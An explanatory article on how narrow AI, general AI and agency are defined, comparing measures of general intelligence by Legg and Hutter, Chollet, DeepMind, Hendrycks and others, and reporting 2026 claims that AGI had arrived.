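# Narrow AI, General AI and the Preconditions for AI Agency

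## What do narrow AI, general AI and agency mean?

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising speech. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though researchers dispute the exact threshold. Agency is harder to define. Engineers use "agent" for any system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions toward a goal. Philosophers, and most people in ordinary speech, usually also require that the goals and reasons be the agent's own.

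People often argue that narrow AI is different in kind from general AI, and that a machine would need considerable ability and equipment before it could act as an agent in its own right. They conclude that society can benefit from AI now and treat worries about such machines as a separate matter. The strength of this argument depends heavily on what "narrow", "general" and "agent" mean, and people have used these terms in several incompatible ways.

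Even the term "AI" has no settled definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* defines it as the field devoted to building artificial animals and, for many, artificial persons, or at least things that appear to be animals or persons. AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021), an annotated edition of a 2016 report by a Stanford study panel, prefers the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's definition of intelligence as whatever enables an entity to function appropriately and with foresight in its environment. An artificial animal would be an agent, but Nilsson's definition could also cover a calculator, which the panel placed on the spectrum of intelligence.

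### Where the terms came from

The distinction between "weak" and "strong" AI concerns whether a computer can have a mind, not how broad its abilities are. Searle (1980) drew it in *Minds, brains, and programs*. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment now called the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching symbols to other symbols purely by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call these symbols a story,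 questions and answers, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is running the program but understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

One reply was that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do every step in his head, so that he contained the entire system, and still not know what any of the words meant. Philosophers still disagree about this. Searle was responding to claims about a program built by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying, it could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this. The program was clearly narrow AI, yet its supporters made the strong-AI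 claim that it understood the stories. Conversely, if Searle is right, a computer could do every job a person can do without understanding anything.

Later writers blurred the two ideas. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for something close to human-level AI and paired it with "narrow AI". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2007), who believed he had picked up "narrow AI" from one of Kurzweil's books, applied it to systems that are highly intelligent in one domain. His examples were IBM's chess program Deep Blue and the Stanford car that had won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a driverless race. He said that people in the 1960s expected programs like these to be big steps toward machines that can really think, but that decades of work had shown that progress in narrow AI contributes rather little to general AI. Much of the case for treating the two as separate depends on this claim. However,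 it is the judgement of one researcher with a rival programme to promote, and it concerned programs such as Deep Blue and Mathematica, so it doesn't automatically apply to later systems with quite different designs.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He added that such systems did not have to be conscious, or have any competence beyond what their application required, as long as they could replace human brains in running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle.

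Few people noticed Gubrud's phrase, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001; Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers "2002 or so". Both accounts have Goertzel looking for a title for a book he was editing with Cassio Pennachin. The working title had been "Real AI", which he thought too provocative because, as he said in a 2013 MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, narrow AI is real AI too. "Strong AI" also had drawbacks, since Searle had already given it a meaning and its opposite, "weak AI", didn't suit a chess player as strong as Deep Blue.

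As Burnell and colleagues quote it, the book defined AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. Gubrud's definition includes a perfectly obedient machine that does whatever work it is given, but the book's seems to exclude that machine, or at least to require some self-direction from it. So when someone claims that general AI will be an agent, or that it need not be, the first thing to check is whether the claim is a finding or just follows from their definition.

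Lawyers and companies have since added the term "general-purpose AI" for models that can be used for many tasks, whether or not they match people. This is a much weaker notion than AGI, but the similar names are easy to confuse.

### The moving boundary

What counts as intelligence in a machine also shifts over time, which researchers call the AI effect. People commonly quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. In his *CV*, Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 and gives the wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He explains it as a remark about human pride, since people who define humanity by its unique intelligence have to find another name for anything a machine or an animal turns out to be able to do. AI100's panel describes a more mundane version, in which people get used to a technology,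 stop calling it AI, and move the label to something newer. Aalto University's course text *Defining artificial intelligence* gives "just software" as the usual phrase for the old achievements.

A more charitable reading is that people guessed wrong about what chess requires. Bailey points out in *Reframing the "AI Effect"* that people once expected a chess champion to need something like full human intelligence, because humans draw on many abilities when they play and nobody could see another way to play well. Then Deep Blue won, even though it could only play chess.

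Both readings probably fit some cases. If Bailey is right, success at a single impressive task is poor evidence of generality, which is a good reason to distinguish narrow from general AI. But if "narrow" comes to mean "already working", every benefit people now get from AI will count as a benefit of narrow AI, and the claim that the benefits don't depend on general AI will be true by definition. To avoid this, "narrow" has to refer to the breadth of what a system can do, however familiar or unglamorous the system has become.

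### Models, tools and harnesses

Much of the current debate is about systems built around language models. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict how passages of text continue, adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions across an enormous amount of text. It writes one fragment at a time, adding each to its input before producing the next. Because the training text includes law, cooking, chemistry and computer code, a single model can be used for all of them.

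A good guess at how a text continues isn't necessarily a correct or useful answer, so developers add reinforcement learning. A program attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical score, and training adjusts the program to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a game, the score can depend on whether the program wins. For a language model, it can be a rating based on human preferences or the result of an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. When a task takes many steps, training can make the whole sequence that led to a good result more likely.

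On its own, a language model only produces output. Tool use lets some of this output have further effects. The model produces a request in an agreed format, such as a web search or a computer command, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The software around the model that does this is called the harness. It also stores instructions and notes, and starts the model again for each new step.

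Suppose a person asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The harness sends the request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to open a file, and the harness returns the contents. The model then requests a change to one line, followed by a test run. The tests fail, so the harness adds the error message to the model's input, and the loop continues until the tests pass or the harness reaches a limit on time or money. Without the harness, the model could write about the bug but could not open the file, edit it or run the tests.

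This raises the awkward question of what exactly is intelligent, or general, or an agent. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and partly because the components may be hard to separate. They concede that it is strange for the intelligence evaluators attribute to a model to depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. The same dependence is unsurprising for autonomy, because how long a system can keep working plainly depends on the loop it runs in and on what its owner permits.

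### Generality, performance and autonomy

AI100's panel held that a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, degree of autonomy and generality, and not in kind. Goertzel, too, insists that how general an intelligence is and how much of it there is are separate questions. It helps to keep three scales in view:

- **Generality** is the breadth of tasks a system can handle.
- **Performance** is how well it does them, usually in comparison with people.
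- **Autonomy** is how far it proceeds without human direction or approval.

These are all matters of degree. Generality has no maximum that a real system could reach. Goertzel describes theoretical work by Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber showing that unlimited computing power would allow unlimited general intelligence, but he notes that these designs need more computing power than the physical universe contains. AGI as he uses the term, and presumably human intelligence too, falls somewhere between that extreme and Deep Blue.

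Four systems show that an AI can be high on one scale and low on another. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks.

| System | Generality | Performance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | One game | Beat the world champion in a 1997 match | Chose its own moves, but only within a game |
| AlphaFold | Protein structure | Close to laboratory accuracy for many proteins | Very low: returns a prediction and stops |
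| Chatbot without tools | Very broad | Uneven: expert on some tasks, poor on others | Low: each reply waits for a person's message |
| Coding agent | Broad model, applied mainly to software | Often strong, but uneven | High within a task: works for hours toward a goal a person set |

Deep Blue and AlphaFold are equally easy to call narrow, but only Deep Blue selected actions against an opponent. AlphaFold also fits the performance scale badly, since nobody predicts protein shapes by hand and the natural comparison is with a laboratory measurement. The chatbot has what researchers call a jagged profile, meaning that it is strong at some cognitive tasks and weak at others that people find easy, so any single figure for its performance is misleading.

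The chatbot and the coding agent can use the same model. Adding a harness makes the system much more autonomous without changing what the model knows, so autonomy can vary while the model stays fixed. In practice, autonomy still depends partly on the model's ability, because a weak model in a good harness will soon get stuck.

### Agents and agency

Deep Blue and the coding agent are both agents in the engineering sense, though Deep Blue's environment was much smaller. A thermostat might also qualify under a loose definition. AlphaFold and the chatbot are closer to tool AI, meaning systems that answer or compute on request and do not pursue goals in the world.

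Agency in the demanding sense means acting from goals and reasons that are the system's own. How long the coding agent works doesn't settle whether it has this kind of agency, since a person chose its goal. Searle remarked that people say a door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and he explained the habit by the fact that "our tools are extensions of our purposes". He was writing about understanding, but one can also ask whether making the tests pass is the coding agent's own goal or its user's.

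In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief or a desire is. It is derivative when a thing has it only thanks to somebody else, and original when the thing has it independently. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of a chess computer, whose intentionality at most derives from that of its programmers. Functionalists, who hold that having a mind is a matter of running the right kind of process, reply that a sophisticated enough program would have original intentional states of its own. Because philosophers disagree about what makes such states a program's own, a claim that AI has or lacks agency is hard to assess until its author says which sense of "own" is meant.

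### The argument

With the terms fixed, the argument comes to three claims.

1. **Narrow AI differs from general AI.** Competence at one task or a small family of tasks, however impressive, is not competence across most or all cognitive tasks, and progress toward one need not be progress toward the other.
2. **An AI system would need certain capabilities and infrastructure before it could act with real agency.** The capabilities might include planning and memory, and the infrastructure computing power, money and access to other systems. If "real agency" has only the engineering sense, coding agents have it already. If it has the demanding sense, the list of preconditions depends on what makes a goal a system's own.
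3. **The near-term benefits of AI can therefore be separated from concerns about such systems.** The "therefore" needs two further assumptions: that the benefits come from systems that are neither general nor agents, and that researchers and governments can advance those systems without also advancing the others.

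## How is general AI defined, and what does each definition measure?

Anyone who distinguishes narrow AI from general AI needs a way to tell when a system has become general. The early tests were informal. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recounts that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that a later "coffee test" required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Researchers have since proposed more careful definitions, but they disagree about what to measure. Some definitions measure reward, while others measure how efficiently a system learns, how many things it does well, how closely its abilities match a person's, or how much paid work it can take over. A few critics think that no threshold is worth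 defining. A system can therefore be general under one definition and narrow under another. The definitions also differ on whether a general system has to be autonomous.

### Reward across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express this as a formula. They use "agent" in its engineering sense. The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number for how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins it should always guess one head, but if the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. Any game, problem or test seems to fit this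 format.

The formula adds up the agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, with a maximum of 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence is the best.

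Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits:

| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | |
| Specialist's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist's reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |

The generalist scores only slightly higher than the specialist. If it earned 0.55 in each environment, its total would fall to about 0.48, and the specialist would count as more intelligent despite being useless in two of the three environments. The specialist scores this high only because it has mastered the simplest environment. If it had mastered the most complex one instead, its total would be 0.125.

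Deep Blue would score low on Legg and Hutter's formula, because chess takes many bits to describe and so gets little weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter conclude that it would score below a very crude learner that records which actions have earned reward so far and picks the best one nine times out of ten. The formula therefore distinguishes narrow systems from general ones only by degree, with no score at which an agent becomes general. It also doesn't use human performance as a reference point. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how well a human would score, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

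Nobody can calculate the real score, because nobody can compute K. Running every program, starting with the shortest, until one produces the description of the environment doesn't work, because some programs run forever and there is no general way to tell these from slow ones. No other method works either. Suppose a program could compute K for any string of symbols. Somebody could add a few lines that go through all possible strings in order and print the first one whose K is above a million bits. The whole program would be far shorter than a million bits (if it weren't, they could choose a larger number). Yet it would print a string that, by the definition of K, no program that short can print, so no program can compute K.

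A practical test can only approximate the universal intelligence measure. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and weighting each result by the length of the program that defines the environment. Legg and Veness (2011) continue this work in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and say that building such a test is not straightforward.

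Another problem is that K depends on the programming language. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one into the other, but even a few bits can matter. In the toy case, a second language might take 3 bits to describe the specialist's best environment and 1 and 2 bits to describe the other two. The specialist's total would drop from 0.5 to 0.125, so a generalist earning 0.55 in every environment would lose under the first language and win easily under the second. Legg and Hutter reply that the choice between simple languages should make little difference to highly capable agents, though they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

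*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter defend the appeal by pointing to intelligence tests. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but test designers would mark that answer wrong. This is good evidence that people prize simplicity in puzzles written by other people, but weaker evidence that simple environments deserve the most weight when judging how a machine will cope with the world.

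Legg and Hutter's definition makes every intelligent system an agent in the engineering sense by definition. They grant that something might be intelligent without having any objective, but they set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. The agency they require is fairly weak. The environment determines what earns reward, so the goal need not be the agent's own in any demanding sense, and the formula does not include whether a person has to approve each action.

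### Efficiency at learning new skills

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since children learn quickly but can't yet do very much. Fast learning contributes to the score in their formula because a slow learner misses out on reward. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning and treats skill only as its product.

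His reason is that developers can buy skill. With unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, they can make a system excellent at any task they know about in advance, and its excellence will be no guide to how it handles a task they didn't foresee. He therefore divides what a system achieves by what it had to work with. Each task contributes, roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

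Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of a good solution that someone would still have to write if they already had the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. The full formula averages over the different ways training might go and over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight for the tasks that people value more.

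Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs 0.3 units of experience and the other needs 0.7. The first scores 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 2 and the second scores 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 1. The first counts as twice as intelligent, although both end up performing the task equally well.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A program is given two labelled points, −0.75 marked "false" and 0.15 marked "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is to answer "true" for any number above zero. The next point is −0.1, and its label is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that the simplest account of past data can discard information needed for future cases, which is in tension with Legg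 and Hutter's trust in Occam's razor. The example shows that simplicity can mislead, but not that it usually does, because the result depends on the choice of the third point. If that point had been labelled "false", the short rule would have succeeded and the longer program would have failed.

Chollet also denies that any system could be general in an absolute sense, and he compares human intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and does well at sports that played no part in human evolution, but could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. So Chollet treats generality as a spectrum that makes sense only for a stated range of tasks, and recommends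 the range that people can learn. A human-like general AI would learn those tasks about as efficiently as people do. His test, ARC, consists of grid puzzles that he designed to require no language or schooling, only basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes.

One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of it. The doubt seems reasonable. A system that already knows law, chemistry and programming can do a great deal, and an employer may not care how much data it took to learn them. Chollet replies that he wants a measure that helps researchers build and test flexible systems, not the one true definition of intelligence. For that purpose, it makes sense to discount what developers put in by hand. His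 formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so in practice researchers can only approximate it.

Legg and Hutter raise a different objection, that efficiency has no place in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. The argument is persuasive about brain size and computing power, but it does little to weaken Chollet's definition, because his formula counts information rather than either of those. Legg and Hutter also accept that an agent that learns quickly from data does better on their own measure.

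Chollet's definition does not include autonomy. For his formalism, he assumes that the system's goal is to produce skilled programs, and he says that he does not model why it should pursue this goal. A system that learned extremely well, but only when someone gave it something to learn, could still get the highest score.

### Breadth and depth

In a 2023 preprint, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed Levels of AGI, a grid that classifies systems by performance (No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso or Superhuman) and by whether they are narrow or general. Deep Blue would rank high among narrow systems, while the researchers rated ChatGPT and Gemini as Emerging general systems. According to Scientific American, a system at this level does about as well as an untrained person, or slightly better, on many kinds of mental work, including learning new skills.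 Aguilera Briones (2026) adds in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to the Competent level, which no public system had reached in the original assessment.

The grid is useful because it stops people from treating a very strong narrow system as halfway to a general one, and lets them call a chatbot a kind of AGI without claiming that it matches a skilled professional. However, the proposal didn't specify which tasks to test, how many a system must handle to count as general, or how to establish the human level for comparison. Morris responds that choosing the right tasks remains an active area of research. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but until someone chooses the tasks, two people can use the same grid and put the same system in different columns.

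Dividing AI into only narrow and general also leaves no place for intermediate systems. A system that could do nearly all office work but was no good at anything else would be far broader than a chess program and far narrower than a person. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have responded by proposing five levels of generality. This makes room for intermediate cases and fits better with Chollet's view that generality is a spectrum, but someone still has to decide which tasks count toward each level.

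The DeepMind researchers put autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool to AI as an agent. So on their account, a system can become more general without anyone giving it more freedom to act.

### Matching a human profile

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) supply the list of tasks that the grid lacks. They define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of research on test results. They divide cognition into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and count a system as AGI if it scores 100%. The tasks are adapted from tests that psychologists use on people. One question describes Mary carrying a can of mouldy crisps to the checkout and asks whether she is likely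 to know about the mould. Other tasks include putting nonsense words in alphabetical order and recalling a person's name from the day before.

They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
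| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Because the total is an ordinary average, strength in one domain can make up for complete failure in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that mental abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one will hold back the rest.

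One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its overall score would fall from 57% to zero, the same as GPT-4's. Fourati, who starts from a slightly higher average of 58%, reports a geometric mean of 16%. This figure is above zero only because the calculation replaces every zero with a tiny positive number. The harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily, is 0% even with this adjustment.

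The geometric mean, though stricter, depends heavily on whether the weakest score is exactly zero or merely very small, which a tester can hardly establish. If GPT-5 could do just 1% of what the memory-storage domain requires, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 57.1%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 39%. Fourati proposes averaging the results across a range of means, from the ordinary to the harmonic, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a later set of Chollet's puzzles. This is rather thin support, since it compares very few models and there is no obvious reason why a puzzle score should equal a measure of overall intelligence.

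Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the point about averages. They say other weightings would be reasonable and the total could be misleading, since a system that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total.

Whether the zero is right depends on where evaluators draw the boundary of the system. Developers often make up for a model's poor memory by putting long documents into its input or letting it search a database, and a harness can save notes between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't regard them as a substitute for learning from experience, because long inputs are expensive and become impractical when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. On the whole-system approach that Burnell and colleagues favour, however, saved notes could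 count as memory. A coding agent would then have some memory, and the geometric mean would no longer be zero, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

Burnell and colleagues also start from human psychology, but argue that existing tests, including those by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their framework has ten faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and impulse control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

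Under their protocol, evaluators would test a system on tasks whose answers it could not have seen in training, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. A large and representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile shows what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. There is no overall score, so a strength in one faculty can't cancel out a weakness in another. A system that falls below the median person in any faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks. One that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anybody in the sample, although the researchers would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even from that.

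Comparing systems with real people is clearly better than using a score that different graders can estimate for themselves. But the comparison is still only a plan. The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how a weakness in a particular faculty affects practical work. Some human faculties may matter little for machines, which can sometimes reach the same result in another way.

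Neither profile includes autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning 1% of the total score, so a system could score 99% without being able to plan. They also list self-sustaining AI as a separate category that could arrive before or after AGI. Burnell and colleagues give planning and self-control a larger place by making executive functions one of the ten faculties. However, they distinguish a system's abilities from its tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, and leave the tendencies out of the framework. A system could have every ability that goal-directed action requires and still act only when asked.

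### Economic value

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is the only major definition that explicitly requires autonomy. A system that could answer any professional question perfectly would not qualify if it needed a person to ask each question and carry out the advice.

The charter's definition is appealing because many people care about AGI for what it might do to jobs and prosperity, and a good test score doesn't guarantee useful work. But what counts as "most economically valuable work" changes as AI improves. Once machines can do a job cheaply, the job is worth less, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. One could fix the list of jobs at a particular date, but the definition doesn't include one.

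It is also unclear whether the definition covers physical work. Many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse, an observation called Moravec's paradox. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it became obvious that robots would continue to handle objects poorly. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. This restriction is sensible for a test of thinking, but it excludes plumbing, nursing and farming, which are all economically valuable.

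Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions altogether, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The objection is decisive against a profit threshold but has less force against the definition in OpenAI's charter, because an iPhone doesn't outperform people at most work, and a machine that did would need to be very broad. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

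Small changes in an economic definition can shift forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and gives 2116 as the date by which the full automation of labour becomes as likely as not. These forecasts are old for the field, and the dates themselves deserve little weight. But the 69-year gap suggests that many people see a great difference between machines being able to do the work and machines actually doing it.

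### Doing without a threshold

Some critics accept that AI systems are becoming more capable and more general, but deny that any point in that progress deserves special treatment. Passing an agreed test of general intelligence need not be as unmistakable as the first nuclear explosion, or have such immediate consequences. Businesses would still have to build products around the system, train their staff and reorganise their work, which took decades with earlier technologies such as electricity. The system's power would depend on what people connected it to and allowed it to do. On this view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody an immediate reason to act differently.

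This argument is convincing about power, because a system's consequences depend on its surroundings as well as on the properties a definition describes. Its prediction of slow adoption assumes that AI will spread the way electricity did, but software can spread much faster than wiring, especially if it can help with its own installation. Someone who rejects a single threshold for AGI can still use other thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues list several other kinds of AI that could matter strategically before AGI arrives, including systems that could engineer a pandemic or run a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A government could reasonably watch for those without deciding what AGI is.

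Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Different problems need different abilities, and strength in one can mean weakness in another. Young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, but for the same reason they are poor long-term planners. Chollet would agree that human intelligence is specialised, but he keeps the word "general" and gives it the more modest meaning of breadth across the tasks that people can learn. Gopnik's point is a serious problem for the idea of universal intelligence, but it largely leaves this relative sense of "general" intact. It is also a further reason to prefer a profile of abilities to a single score, because a profile can show when strength in one ability has weakened another.

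Aguilera Briones argues that the dispute is about the meaning of the term itself. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", which competent speakers keep disagreeing about because the words evaluate things as well as describe them. Aguilera Briones thinks that "general intelligence" has several, though not necessarily all, of the features Gallie identified. Whether a system counts as better than the average human at cognitive tasks depends largely on unstated choices about which humans, tasks and testing conditions to use, and more evidence about what the system can do won't settle those choices.

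Aguilera Briones tests the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against each family of definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Only the performance-based approach supports the claim. The approaches based on levels, psychological profiles and skill acquisition do not, and the economic approach is inconclusive without evidence that machines are replacing workers. Those who reject a threshold give no verdict. One person chose the definitions, devised the criteria and did the scoring, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that others would have to repeat the exercise to validate it. The evidence also predates the systems of 2026. Even so, the basic result, that the verdict depends on the definition, is easy to reproduce from the definitions themselves. With the same ten test scores, GPT-5 was more than halfway to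 AGI under an ordinary average and at zero under a geometric one.

Laws and contracts that mention AGI need a definition now, even though the disagreement may well be temporary. If a system eventually met every proposed definition, few people would still care which was correct. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that it is "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits all the definitions. Aguilera Briones adds that whoever sets the definition also decides when somebody can announce that AGI has arrived, and that some of those who propose definitions stand to profit from the announcement. That is a good reason for a government not to adopt a definition just because a leading company uses it, though the profit motive doesn't make the definition wrong.

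### The definitions compared

The fourth column of this table shows which definitions require agency or autonomy. Two of them make one or the other a condition of being intelligent or general, and the rest neither require nor rule out either.

| Definition | What it counts | When a system is general | Place of autonomy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight for simple ones | No threshold; only higher and lower scores | Requires an agent in the engineering sense | Nobody can compute it, and scores depend on the programming language |
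| Skill acquisition (Chollet) | New skill relative to prior knowledge and experience | When it learns the human range of tasks about as efficiently as people | None | Gives little credit for useful skills that took a lot of data |
| Levels of AGI (Google DeepMind, 2023) | Performance, separately for narrow and general systems | When it handles a wide range of tasks; "Competent" is closest to older ideas of AGI | On a separate scale | No agreed list of tasks |
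| AGI score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Results in ten domains of human ability | At 100% | None; planning is worth 1% | An average can hide a complete failure |
| Cognitive profile (Burnell and colleagues) | Percentage of people outperformed in each of ten faculties | No fixed cut-off; a serious weakness in any faculty counts against it | None, though planning and self-control are among the abilities | Good tests are missing for several faculties |
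| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | When it outperforms people at most of it | Required | The set of valuable work changes as machines improve |
| No threshold | Particular abilities and their effects | Never, or only in hindsight | A separate matter | Of no help where a law or contract already mentions AGI |

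## Are the AI systems of 2026 narrow or general?

In September 2026, two AI industry executives said that general AI had arrived. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can operate ordinary software by itself. When reporters asked Greg Brockman, the company's president, whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model". He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

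In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the model after it would probably cross most people's threshold for AGI. Android Authority noted at Astra's launch that OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI.

Huang, whose company sells AI chips, was more definite. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that he credited Astra's training on 100,000 Nvidia chips, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that he promised many more. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, and Huang replied that AGI had already been achieved, according to Fortune (2026).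 TechSpot reports that on an earnings call in the summer he called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived "for certain tasks", a phrase that, taken literally, nearly contradicts the "general" in AGI.

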